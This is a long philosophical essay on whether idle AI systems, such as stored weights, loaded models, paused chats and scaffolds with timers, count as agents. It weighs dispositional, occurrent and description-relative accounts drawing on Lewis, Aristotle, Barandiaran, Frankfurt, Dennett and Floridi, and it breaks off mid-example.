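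Lewis's repair is to look for the property that would do the causing. When a glass breaks, some feature of its structure combines with the blow to produce the break, and he calls this feature the causal basis of its fragility. Slightly simplified, his proposal is as follows:

A thing is disposed at a given time to do M when C occurs if and only if it has at that time an intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M.

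An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as a glass's shape but not its distance from London. The requirement that the thing keep B deals with finks. The guarded model has a pattern of weights in memory that would produce an answer if it stayed there, so the model is disposed to answer even though the security software would erase the pattern. The empty chip has no such pattern, so it is not disposed to answer even though the pattern would arrive in time. Lewis's full version also requires B to be everything the thing itself contributes. A chip holding half a model, with the other half due to arrive along with the prompt, would fail that requirement.

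The repair doesn't deal with masks, such as packing material that stops a glass from breaking when struck, even though the glass keeps its structure. Schlosser tries to solve this problem with a further revision in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*. Lewis preferred to describe the disposition more exactly, as a disposition to break when struck *without packing*, and he suspected that any remaining disagreement was only about book-keeping. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis in a similar way, saying that the glass in its box is no longer disposed to break when struck, though it is disposed to break when struck out of the box.

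The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension between Lewis's reply and his principle that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. For practical purposes, such duplicates are common among AI systems. A company can run two copies of the same weights, with only one behind a filter. If the unfiltered copy is disposed to answer a question about explosives, Lewis's principle implies that the filtered copy is too.

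We can decide whether the filtered copy is an agent without settling this. A gagged man can't speak, but he can still try. Even if he has lost the disposition to be heard when he shouts, he keeps the disposition to be heard when he shouts without a gag, and nobody would think him less of an agent. Likewise, if an unfiltered model has a capacity to act, it keeps that capacity when a filter is added.

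### Able in general and able now

Philosophers say that a pianist in an airport with no piano has the general ability to play, which she keeps wherever she goes, but lacks the specific ability, which also requires an instrument and an opportunity to play it. Similarly, a booking assistant that has lost its internet connection still has the general ability to book trains, but lacks the specific ability while it is offline.

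Being an agent seems to require only general abilities. A man tied to a chair has few specific abilities left, but he is still an agent. So if an idle model lacks only the opportunity to use its abilities, it has lost nothing that matters on the dispositional view. The comparison with the pianist is imperfect, because she still decides whether to play once she has a piano, whereas a prompt seems to combine the opportunity with something closer to the decision.

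According to *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, both abilities and dispositions can lie dormant, as a vase stays fragile in bubble wrap. But not every disposition is an ability. The paper's examples include tendencies to get angry when provoked and to take on more than one's fair share of departmental work. A language model may similarly be disposed to invent a court case when a lawyer asks for a precedent, but this is a failing and hardly an ability. Its disposition to translate a letter correctly is a better candidate for an ability.

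The difference between the two is not obvious. G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century English philosopher, suggested that "she could have done it" may mean "she would have done it if she had chosen to". On that proposal, a model has abilities only if it can choose. Someone who agrees with Keshet that sampling is not choosing would then deny that a model has any abilities, while accepting every conditional about what it would output.

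### Capacities that depend on the surroundings

McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can gain or lose them without itself changing. For example, a key can no longer open a front door once the owner changes the lock, though the key is the same. McKitrick gives vulnerability as an example. A town becomes more vulnerable when its garrison leaves, even if its walls and gates stay the same.

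Lewis thought that all dispositions were intrinsic, apart from any dependence on the laws of nature. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to bother because his very big brother will make sure that anyone who does so suffers for it. Lewis says that the disposition behind the danger is therefore the brother's, not Willie's. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, also takes dispositions to be intrinsic, and appeals to the intuition that an object would have its dispositions even if nothing else existed. He could say that the key is still disposed to open locks of a certain shape, and that the owner has merely removed the only such lock.

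This disagreement matters in practice for AI systems because many scaffolds run on one company's computer and call a model on another's. Suppose an assistant on a laptop is due to sort the owner's email at six in the morning, but the model's provider closes the owner's account at midnight. Nothing on the laptop has changed, but the assistant will do nothing useful at six. McKitrick's view allows that the laptop had an extrinsic disposition to sort email and lost it at midnight. On Lewis's view, the disposition would always have belonged to a larger system that included the provider's machines, not to the laptop itself.

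Lewis's description seems better here. If the laptop alone was the agent, then a change in a billing record somewhere else made an agent cease to exist. It is easier to believe that the provider cut an agent off from one of its parts. Willie's case is only partly similar, since he contributes nothing to the beating that his brother hands out, whereas the laptop supplies the goal, the notes and the access to the email.

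### Four idle systems

The verdicts in this table depend on the assumption that a running model, with whatever scaffold it needs, is an agent. For anyone who rejects that assumption, the answer in every row is "no".

| Idle system | What would set it off | What has the capacity | Is there an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File of weights on a disk | Somebody loads the file and then sends a prompt | Nothing yet | No |
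| Loaded weights with no conversation | A prompt | The machine with the model in memory | Yes |
| Conversation between turns | The user's next message | The transcript with a model ready to continue it | Yes, while such a model is available |
| Scaffold with a stored goal and a timer | The passing of time | The scaffold with its model | Yes, while it can reach the model |

A system with loaded weights is the simplest case, since a prompt would start a computation without anyone adding or repairing anything. It has the general ability to reply and, if its connection works, the specific ability too. It has no particular project, but the standard theory can allow for this because the theory is about what certain desires would cause if the system had them.

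An idle conversation can continue from its own history, but the basis of that capacity may change when somebody uses it. Lewis describes a glass that, if struck, would instantly lose the structure that makes it fragile and gain a different structure that also makes it fragile. The glass would break, but the break would not manifest the fragility it had before the blow. Similarly, a provider might move each old conversation to a newer model when the user next writes. The user would get a reply, but not from anything that was ready to reply while she was away, so if there was an agent during that time, a different one may have replied.

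On the dispositional view, the timer adds little to the scaffold's claim to be an agent, although starting without anyone's help makes it look more like an agent than the others. The timer changes what triggers the system, but whether the system is an agent depends on what it would do once started. A dishwasher with a delayed start also begins by itself, and that doesn't make it an agent. Chai and Railton's vacuum cleaner has its modest status as an agent because it adjusts its behaviour to the room and the dust, and it would still do so if its owner had to press a button first.

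The file is harder to judge than the table suggests, because it meets some of the conditions in Lewis's repaired analysis but not all of them. If software loads the weights on request, a prompt and the pattern on the disk would together help to cause a reply, and the file would keep its pattern throughout. But the analysis also requires that *the thing itself* give the response, and the machine gives the reply, not the file. Apart from a delay, the machine as a whole is in the same position as one with the model already in memory. It has the capacity, and the file is one of its parts. Mele makes a similar point about people when he says that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things.

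### Whether the view lets in too much

Critics can still object that defining an agent by what it would do under some condition includes too much. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, printed at 500 to a page, would fill 350 million pages. If somebody scanned those pages, loaded the numbers onto suitable chips and typed a question, the system would answer. An untrained network, whose weights are still random, would also answer if somebody first spent months training it. If conditionals like these are enough for agency, the printed pages and the untrained network are both agents.

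In *On the Soul* (Book II, chapter 5), Aristotle draws a helpful distinction by comparing three people. The first knows grammar only in the sense that, as a human being, he can learn it. The second has learned grammar and can use it when he wishes, if nothing external prevents him. The third is using it now to recognise a particular letter as an A. The first two are both "potentially" knowers, but in different senses. The first has to change through instruction to reach the second's condition, whereas the second only has to exercise what he already has to reach the third's. Aristotle doubts that this second step is an alteration at all, or at least thinks it must be a different kind of alteration.

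In the first chapter of the same book, he calls having knowledge without using it a "first actuality", and using it a further actuality. Commentators often also call the first actuality a "second potentiality", because it is a potentiality for use. A defender of the dispositional view can say that an agent is something that has reached this condition, which excludes a being that could only *become* able to act.

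An untrained network is like the person who has never studied grammar. It has no capacity to do anything that looks like action until training changes its weights. A loaded model is like the person who has learned grammar and isn't using it, since a run relies on the model's weights without changing them. These comparisons seem right, and they don't depend on how long training or starting a reply takes. A slow machine might need a minute to begin its reply, and somebody might train a very small network in seconds.

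The comparison is limited because Aristotle was describing living things. He says in the same chapter that an axe has no soul, because it isn't a natural body with a source of movement and rest in itself. If a running model acts, his distinction shows which stage an idle model has reached, but it gives no reason to think that a running model does act. He also says that his second person can use his knowledge when he wishes, whereas a loaded model has to wait for something to start it. Sight is a closer parallel here, since Aristotle observes later in the chapter that we can think when we like but can perceive only when there is something to perceive.

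The file and the printout don't fit neatly into any of the three places. They need no further training, unlike the untaught person, but they can't use what training has produced, as the person who knows grammar can. They are most like a grammar book, which contains all the grammar without knowing any of it. Aristotle didn't need a place for such a thing among his knowers, because nobody could store everything a student had learned separately from the student, whereas engineers routinely store what a language model has learned in a file.

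The standard theory requires a being to be organised so that certain states would cause certain movements. The file, whether on a disk or on paper, only specifies such an organisation, and no movement would follow from it until somebody built or supplied a machine organised in that way. This holds even though a machine can load the file in minutes, whereas a reader has to study a grammar book for years, and even though the file fixes almost everything about how the machine will then respond. The dispositional view can therefore exclude the warehouse, the file and the untrained network without excluding the loaded model.

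It is sometimes unclear whether an event triggers a capacity or supplies it. For example, a provider may keep half of a large model on the chip and fetch the rest from disk during each run. The sensible candidate for the agent is the whole machine, including the disk and the software that moves the weights, since it would be silly to say that the chip becomes an agent when the last block of weights arrives and stops being one when the software clears it. If the disk were in a vault and a technician had to fetch it, the whole would include the technician, and it would be much less clear that it was a single thing with the capacity to act.

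## The occurrent view: there is an agent only while something is going on

Occurrent accounts tie being an agent to some current activity, so they deny that a loaded model is an agent throughout a month in which it computes nothing. A dispositional account can count it as one. On the strict occurrent view, an agent exists only while it acts. A moderate view allows for agents between actions, as long as some ongoing activity keeps them in existence or guides what they do. A man daydreaming in a deckchair may be doing nothing, and the strict view then excludes him. A moderate view can still count him as an agent, because his heart is beating, his cells are repairing themselves and he would notice if it began to rain.

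An idle model fails the strict test because it isn't acting. It may also fail a moderate test, depending on which activity an agent has to sustain and whether the software around the model can sustain that activity for it.

### Gaps between actions

The strict form of this view gives odd results for people. Suppose a woman switches on a kettle, stares out of the window for a minute with nothing particular in mind, and then makes tea. On the strict view, an agent stops existing when she lets go of the switch, and one starts existing when she reaches for the teapot. Nothing happens to her in that minute that would explain so drastic a change. The strict view also makes it hard to say who starts an action, because there is no agent until the action has begun. A defender can reply that deciding to make tea is already an act, but the same puzzle then arises about who made the decision.

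The defender might instead treat "agent" as a word like "passenger". A woman is a passenger only while she is travelling, but she still exists after she gets off the train. In this sense the strict form is trivially true, because it means only that nobody is acting when nobody is acting. It doesn't settle what sort of thing an idle AI system is, which is what people want to know.

The strict form also needs a rule about which pauses within a language model's reply end an agent, and the model's own workings don't supply one. If every pause did, a single answer could involve hundreds of agents. The whole reply could instead count as one action that short gaps don't interrupt, just as a pianist is still playing during a rest. But the tempo fixes how long a rest lasts, and a pianist who waits much longer has stopped playing. Nothing similar limits a model's pauses.

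### What a bacterium keeps doing

The best-developed moderate account comes from research on artificial life. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for agency, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

They call the first condition individuality, meaning that a system has to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If agents were individuals only in that sense, each would need an observer to pick it out. The observer, being an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell doesn't need an observer to mark it off because it produces its own membrane.

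Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be a source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues consider defining this by energy, so that the agent is whatever powers the interaction, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move almost identically once they are in the air. They settle on "modulation", which means changing the conditions under which the system and its environment affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

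dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S) during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third makes them asymmetric because, for a certain time, the agent's own state changes p, the conditions within its reach. A diver at the edge of a cliff is interacting with solid ground until a few muscle movements put her into free fall. Gravity causes nearly all of her motion after that, but the dive is her action because she changed the conditions.

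Normativity, the remaining condition, requires that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that the system itself generates or has made its own. Planets don't meet this condition, because they can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Neither does a Parkinson's tremor, which comes from the person's own body but isn't an attempt at anything.

The table lists Barandiaran and colleagues' verdicts on five cases and, in the last row, Barandiaran and Almendros's later verdict on ChatGPT. Each verdict applies only to the interaction named. The person with the tremor, for example, is still an agent when she picks up a cup.

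| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
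| ChatGPT | No | Partly | No | No |

The bacterium *E. coli* swims toward sugar by rotating its flagella, thin tails that can turn in either direction. It registers only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling, and it tends to end up where there is more sugar by changing how often its flagella reverse. Its metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that builds its parts and its membrane, needs the sugar as fuel. That network makes the cell an individual and makes sugar good for it and poison bad. It also keeps the cell swimming, which in turn helps keep the network going.

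Barandiaran and colleagues build their full definition on this loop. Put more simply than they put it, a system is an agent in a particular interaction if and only if:

1. it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down if isolated; and
2. it changes the conditions of the interaction in ways that help to maintain some of those processes.

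Barandiaran and colleagues hold a moderate occurrent view. They say that an agent modulates its surroundings at certain times "but not necessarily always", so it can pause between actions, though its network of processes must keep running. They call a frozen snapshot of such a system "nothing but a picture of a dead organization". The phrase "capable of regulating" might seem to allow for an entirely idle agent, but on this view the capacity can go unused for a while only if the processes that have it are running.

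### ChatGPT and the three conditions

A language model does not run in order to keep itself going. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that ChatGPT depends on people and their tools for its existence and upkeep. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be. One candidate is the text passing through the model as a grid of numbers, and another is the set of blocks that transform the grid. The hardware lies beneath both, and they remark that it is indifferent to what kind of processing takes place, "or even to the fact that no processing takes place".

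This remark matters for idle systems because a cell whose metabolism fails begins to fall apart (dormant spores are a hard case), whereas a chip that stops running a model can run it again. A model's activity may help keep it in existence, since companies retire models that nobody uses. But the companies do the work of preserving it, just as owners preserve a violin for centuries because people like its sound. In the table's terms, the model is at best like the kitten, which depends on something else to keep it warm.

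On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that nothing is at risk for ChatGPT and that its standards come from outside. Engineers choose the error measure that determines how its weights change during training. It learned from text full of human purposes, so its answers are structured like purposeful writing, but in their view it doesn't care whether it achieves anything. As evidence, they say it never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it, though it can often find the mistake when asked.

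That evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. The same paper reports that developers now build planning and self-evaluation into reasoning models, and such a model can correct an error before it finishes its answer. The model's standards come from outside it, but that isn't decisive either, because people get many of theirs from parents and teachers. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, provided that the individual internalises the standard and that success or failure has some effect on the individual. A failed answer doesn't change a model's weights. A scaffold may store a note about the failure that changes the next attempt, but it is debatable whether that is enough of an effect, or an effect on the right thing.

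The case against the model is least complete on asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a bare model as reactive, since it responds to a prompt in a way determined by its weights and a little chance. (Whether a response to a prompt can be self-initiated is a separate dispute.) But they concede that the model's output becomes part of its next input, and that scaffolds strengthen this effect by adding memory, plans, self-evaluation, tools and exchanges with other models. With these additions, a model can partly change the conditions that shape its output. For example, an assistant that writes itself a file of instructions has changed the conditions of its later runs, much as the diver's jump changed hers.

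The file also stays changed while the model is idle, so the effects of modulation can outlast the activity that produced them. Barandiaran and Almendros could accept this without changing their verdict, because they hold that asymmetry doesn't make something an agent if it neither maintains itself nor has norms of its own.

### Agents with a history

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a threshold for agency that doesn't assume an agent must be alive or conscious. They begin with the idea that things can be *up to* an agent. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa, but not whether it sheds hair. On their model, an agent's actions and goals are "always influenced" by three factors: its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual; its adaptive repertoire, the ways in which it can interact with its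 surroundings; and its external environment. Its actions and goals alter these factors in turn.

For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, an agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing those it started with. A capuchin monkey that has learned from others to crack open food with a stone may then try the stone on anything it finds. Single-celled organisms, Barandiaran and colleagues' model example of an agent, don't qualify, because how they respond to light, for instance, seems to depend on their species and not on what they have lived through.

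Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of their day were not yet agents, but they find the necessary parts in two systems from 2023. One is a simulated town in which a language model controls each inhabitant and records that inhabitant's actions in a growing memory. When the researchers prompted a character called Isabella to hold a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of them invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. The other system, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to search the web, write code and run real chemistry equipment. Its repertoire included physical actions, but its record reset after each experiment, so it built up no history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that a system should count as a potential agent if it combines a memory like the simulated town's with Coscientist's ability to act in the physical world, and can also extend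 its own tools. They thought such systems might exist by the time their paper appeared.

Their word "always" could mean that *whenever* a system acts or forms a goal, its history, repertoire and surroundings influence the result. It could also mean that this influence is going on *at every moment*, in which case nothing could be an agent while idle.

The first reading suits their purpose better. They use the three factors to explain why two agents of the same type end up behaving differently, and that requires only that the factors influence every action. This reading also fits ordinary agents. A hiker with no phone signal is still an agent, even though news of a rail strike cannot affect her plans until she hears it. An assistant that made a travel plan on Friday and next runs on Monday is similar in this respect. Its stored plan still reflects what it learned on Friday, and the strike will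 affect the plan once the assistant checks the timetable.

On this reading, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't hold an occurrent view, though the word "always" may suggest one. Whether a system meets the history part of their model depends on what it keeps between tasks, not on whether it is active. An assistant that keeps its notes therefore meets that part even when idle. Coscientist lost its notes between tasks, so it lacked a history even while it was working.

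### The coasting driver

Another kind of moderate view requires an agent to watch over what is happening, but not to maintain itself. It draws on the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who asked in "The Problem of Action" (1978) what distinguishes an action from a mere movement of the body. On the standard theory, the difference lies in the mental states that caused the movement. Frankfurt held instead that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it as it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes this as a contrast between prior and sustaining causes.

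Guidance doesn't require doing anything. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) quotes Frankfurt's example of a car coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the controls. The car's movement is still under his guidance, because "he was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so fairly effectively. Di Nucci calls this control passive and thinks it has to be, because defining action by control would be circular if control were itself something people did.

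Frankfurt's account doesn't require the agent to have intentions either. The teaching notes *Mind and Reality* reconstruct his argument, which uses the example of spiders. What a spider does differs from what merely happens to it, and the difference is the same in people. Since spiders don't have intentions, intentions can't explain the difference in either case. This makes guidance attractive to anyone who doubts that language models have intentions but wants to leave open whether they act.

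The coasting driver does not support the case for counting an idle model as an agent, although he too is doing nothing and would respond if something happened. His readiness depends on something that is actually going on, because he can see that the road is clear and would see if a child ran into it. If he fell asleep at the top of the hill and the car followed exactly the same course, he would no longer be guiding it, because he would have stopped watching the road, although he would still know how to drive.

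Di Nucci suggests explaining guidance by abilities and dispositions that a person has without using them, which sounds like the dispositional view. This explanation is compatible with an occurrent one, because the driver's unused disposition to brake depends partly on his eyes being open at that moment. However, guidance is a test of whether somebody is *performing an action*. The driver who falls asleep has stopped driving, but it doesn't follow that he has stopped being an agent. A moderate occurrent view needs an extra premise to reach that conclusion, and Frankfurt's example doesn't provide it.

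### Whether an idle model watches anything

Monitoring takes computation, and an idle model isn't computing, so the model itself isn't monitoring anything. Between turns in a chat, there is also nothing for it to guide, because the last reply is complete and the next one hasn't begun. The coasting car, by contrast, is still moving toward a destination.

An assistant that is waiting for a railway's website to confirm a booking is a closer match. The booking is under way while the model is idle, and if the site returns an error, the scaffold will pass it to the model, which may then try another train. But the model depends on the scaffold to alert it to a problem, whereas the driver can notice for himself that the car is drifting. If the site never answers, the model will stay idle until ordinary code times out and calls it.

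Software can also keep watch continuously. Suppose a scaffold looks after a greenhouse. Every minute, a few lines of ordinary code read a thermometer. If the temperature drops below five degrees, the code calls a model, which works out whether to turn up the heating, close a vent or telephone the owner. On most nights nothing goes wrong and the model never runs. Yet the system watches the greenhouse all night and would step in if necessary.

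This satisfies Frankfurt's description of *purposive* behaviour, which is behaviour that adjusts to compensate for interference. He did not think all purposive behaviour was action. In an example of his that Carter repeats, a person's pupils widen when the light fades. The widening is purposive, but the person isn't guiding it. A mechanism in her body, distinct from the person herself, makes the adjustment.

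The greenhouse system is hard to classify for the same reason. If the agent is the model, the code that reads the thermometer is like an alarm clock, and the model guides nothing in the greenhouse until that code calls it. If the agent is the whole system, something relevant is going on in it all night, and a moderate occurrent view could count it as an agent even while its model is idle. But a thermostat also checks a temperature and acts on it, so monitoring alone can't make the greenhouse system an agent. The case for calling it one has to rest on what the model is disposed to do when called.

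The guidance test is disputed. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews theories built on Frankfurt's idea and argues that the versions proposed so far are problematic. It recommends his other claim, that actions and mere movements differ in kind from the start. On that view, adding a monitor to something that lacks agency does not make it an agent.

### Refraining and omitting

People can be answerable for what they don't do, so an agent's inactivity is sometimes part of its conduct. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are actions, and Di Nucci lists them among the problem cases for the view that every action must be caused by mental states. If an idle system could refrain from or omit something, it would in a sense exercise agency without computing anything.

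Refraining from an act requires more than not doing it. A guest who leaves the last slice of cake for somebody else has noticed the cake and decided not to take it. An idle model can't refrain, because it would have to be running to notice or decide anything, so its silence when a user hasn't written for a week is not a refusal to speak.

Before it became idle, however, a model may have decided not to act. Suppose an assistant compares fares on Friday, works out that tickets will be cheaper on Monday, sets a timer and finishes its run. If running models act at all, it refrained on Friday from buying a ticket, and its inactivity over the weekend carries out that decision. A person who has decided to wait can change her mind on Saturday if she hears that the train is filling up, but the assistant can't unless something in the scaffold monitors for such news. Unlike the driver's descent, then,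 its waiting isn't under its guidance in Frankfurt's sense.

A run can end when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. Barandiaran and colleagues say that, in the extreme case, an agent might be able to modulate an interaction only by halting it. By that standard, stopping could be something the model does, if it meets their other conditions, but staying stopped could not, because the model cannot start again without a timer or some other trigger.

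An omission requires less than refraining does. A lifeguard who has wandered off to lunch omits to rescue a swimmer she never saw, because she could have been at her post and it was her job to be there. Her failure counts as her omission because she is an agent on other grounds. An idle system's failures can't show that it is an agent, since people also say that simple devices fail to do things. If a faulty timer left an assistant idle on the Saturday it was due to pay a bill, people would say that it failed to pay, just as they say that a smoke alarm with a flat battery failed to go off.

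### Whether idleness adds anything to the argument

The biological conditions may rule out agency in running models as well as idle ones, in which case they can't distinguish the two. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also contrast AI with a bacterium that constantly adjusts itself to survive. They argue that current systems lack even basic agency because these systems work within objectives that their designers set. They call systems that follow predetermined chains of cause and effect "inert", and in this sense a chatbot can be inert in the middle of a long conversation.

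If Formosa and colleagues are right, or Barandiaran and Almendros are, a model's being idle makes no difference to whether it is an agent. Idleness can still be evidence that a model's activity doesn't sustain it, since somebody can halt the model for a year without harming it. But one could learn the same thing from a busy model by looking at who supplies its electricity and replaces its broken chips.

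The conditions don't exclude machines. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that the network of processes could consist of patterns of brain activity or of habits, which persist because the creature keeps acting on them. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still bases agency on systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium. A robot might qualify if it had to keep some pattern of its own activity going or lose it for good. Idleness would matter for such a robot, since switching it off would destroy the agent. However, if its engineers could save the pattern to a disk and restore it at will, the pattern would no longer depend on the robot's activity, and the case for calling the robot an agent on this account would be weaker.

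Functionalists object to the requirement that an agent maintain itself. They can say that a plan plays the same causal role in a system whether the system maintains itself or somebody else repairs it. For example, a patient whose heart, lungs and kidneys have all failed may depend entirely on machines and still dictate a will. Barandiaran and Almendros can account for this case because they locate human agency partly in a network of habits that sustains itself through what a person does, and the patient still has that network. The functionalist can then ask why habits that would fade without use should be a better basis for agency than weights that last. Defenders of the requirement reply that a system has a stake in what happens only if it has something it can lose, and that without a stake its goals are somebody else's.

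That reply explains why a hungry animal's search for food is its own. It is less convincing about people, who pursue many goals that do nothing to maintain them. A woman who dies running back into a burning house to save a stranger has acted as fully as anyone can. Her action may have been true to the habits and values that made her who she was, but it didn't preserve them. Having something to lose may be only one of the things that can make a goal an agent's own.

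A functionalist who grants that a running model acts will find it hard to deny that the model is still an agent when idle, because causal roles, like dispositions, depend largely on what a state would cause in various circumstances. She could require an agent to monitor its surroundings constantly, but the code that reads the greenhouse thermometer once a minute meets that requirement. It would be strange if those few lines of ordinary code could turn an idle model into an agent.

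## The view that the answer depends on how the system is described

In the greenhouse, the agent monitors the thermometer all night if we count the whole system as the agent, but not if we count only the model. Some philosophers and computer scientists think such cases are typical. On their accounts, facts about the idle machine alone don't settle whether it is an agent, because the answer also depends on where a description draws the system's boundary, which features it includes and how long a period it covers.

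### What there is to predict

Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can "at least sometimes" explain and predict by ascribing beliefs, desires and similar states to it. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. Someone who takes it works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and expects the system to do the same. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that anything predictable in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he thought some computers were undeniably intentional systems, whether or not a computer could have thoughts or desires.

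Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of notes on Dennett, describes two other ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the system's actual state and the laws of nature. The design stance relies on how the system is meant to work, and often doesn't require looking inside it. For example, people expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because they set it for seven. The intentional stance is worth taking only if it predicts something these two miss or takes much less effort. We learn nothing new about a stone by saying that it wants to stay where it is.

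An idle model's behavior over the next hour can be predicted without knowing its goals, just as a stone's can. If nothing calls the model, it will produce no text. But an hour may be too short a period for judging whether the model is an agent. Physics can predict a diver's path through the air without mentioning what she wants, yet she is still an agent during the dive.

Over a longer period there is more to predict. One example is the assistant that decided on Friday to wait for cheaper tickets and set a timer for Monday. On Saturday, the design stance is enough to predict that a run will start on Monday, but it helps much less in predicting what the assistant will do if the first train is full. Somebody who assumes that the assistant wants a cheap ticket to Lyon and that it believes the meeting starts at eleven can predict that it will look for another early train.

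The method of scoring predictions matters as well as the period. If every minute counted equally, "it will do nothing" would be an excellent prediction for anything that is idle most of the time. Similarly, a desert forecaster who says "no rain" every day is usually right but cannot help anyone who needs to know when floods will come. A sensible score gives more weight to the times when something happens. Dennett's phrase "at least sometimes" also suggests this, though it sets no period.

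Suppose a company loads a model, never sends it a prompt and deletes it a week later. If only predictions about actual events count, the model was never an intentional system, because it had no behaviour to predict. If conditional predictions also count, such as "it would look for an early train if somebody mentioned the meeting", it was an intentional system all week. The second reading fits Dennett's definition better, since that refers to behaviour people *can* predict. It also brings him close to the dispositional view, because being predictable in this way is itself a disposition.

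### One service at two levels

In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) analyse agenthood using a method for stating exactly what a description covers. The method specifies a level of abstraction, which is roughly a choice of which features to observe. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, repeat Floridi's example of a bottle of wine. Someone ordering the wine needs to know its maker, vintage and price, while someone tasting it attends to other things.

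Floridi and Sanders use three criteria for being an agent at a given level. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. "Autonomous" means much less here than it usually does, since even a wound-up kitchen timer is autonomous because it rings without further prompting.

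For example, a user might tell a travel assistant on Friday that she prefers aisle seats, and the assistant stores a note. On Monday at nine, with no new message from anyone, it starts running, checks the fares and books an aisle seat. The table applies the criteria first to the weights alone, with only what is needed to run them, and then to the service as the user experiences it.

| Criterion | Weights alone | Service with timers and memory |
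|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Doubtful: text produces probabilities, but the weights stay the same | Yes: a message changes its notes and plans |
| Autonomous | No: nothing happens without an input | Yes: it starts a run on Monday without a message |
| Adaptable | No: the weights are fixed | Yes: its notes change how it handles the same request |
| Agent at this level? | No | Yes |

A little notation shows how one machine can be both adaptable and not. Let f be the fixed function that the weights compute, m the user's message and n(t) the assistant's notes at time t. Leaving out the random draw, the reply is:

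r = f(m, n(t))

An engineer who observes both the messages and the notes sees a single rule, f, that never changes. The user doesn't see the notes, so to her the rule is g(m) = f(m, n(t)), where m is the message and n(t) is the notes at time t, and g changes whenever the notes do. How autonomous the system seems also depends on the description. To the user, Monday's run seems to start by itself, but if the boundary is drawn around the model, the timer's signal is another stimulus from outside.

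All three criteria concern what a system can do, so whether it meets them doesn't depend on whether the model is running. Described at the user's level, the assistant is an agent even when it is idle, whereas at the level of the weights there is no agent even while the model is generating text.

Specifying the level at which a system is described makes the disagreement clear but doesn't settle which level to use. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents, although Floridi and Sanders had used them to argue that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents. The criteria are also easy to meet, since a heating controller that learns when a household gets up would meet all three at its owner's level. Some engineers would accept that result, as an AI textbook quoted by Symons and Abumusab lists thermostats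 as agents alongside dogs and countries.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023) later applied the idea of undemanding agency to language models. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, he argues that these systems do not think, reason or understand, but can still act successfully. On the standard theory, a system without beliefs or desires can't act at all. Dennett's view also differs from Floridi's, because it attributes both beliefs and agency to a system on the basis of the same predictions.

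Floridi's evidence that the models lack intelligence included ChatGPT's failure, in January 2023, to work out the name of "Laura's mother's only daughter". He acknowledges that such errors soon disappear, so they are weak support for a lasting claim. But his claim about agency doesn't depend on them, because if acting successfully never required understanding, a model that did understand could still act.

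He contrasts this kind of agency with that of a sea wave, which makes a difference to the world but can't learn to do so better. His example of such learning is reinforcement learning, which helped ChatGPT outperform GPT-3. That learning took place in training. The finished model on its own has fixed weights, so it resembles the wave in that respect. The contrast may therefore show that the training process is an agent, rather than the finished model.

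### The rewired heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for whether a system is an agent. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does given the information it has.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

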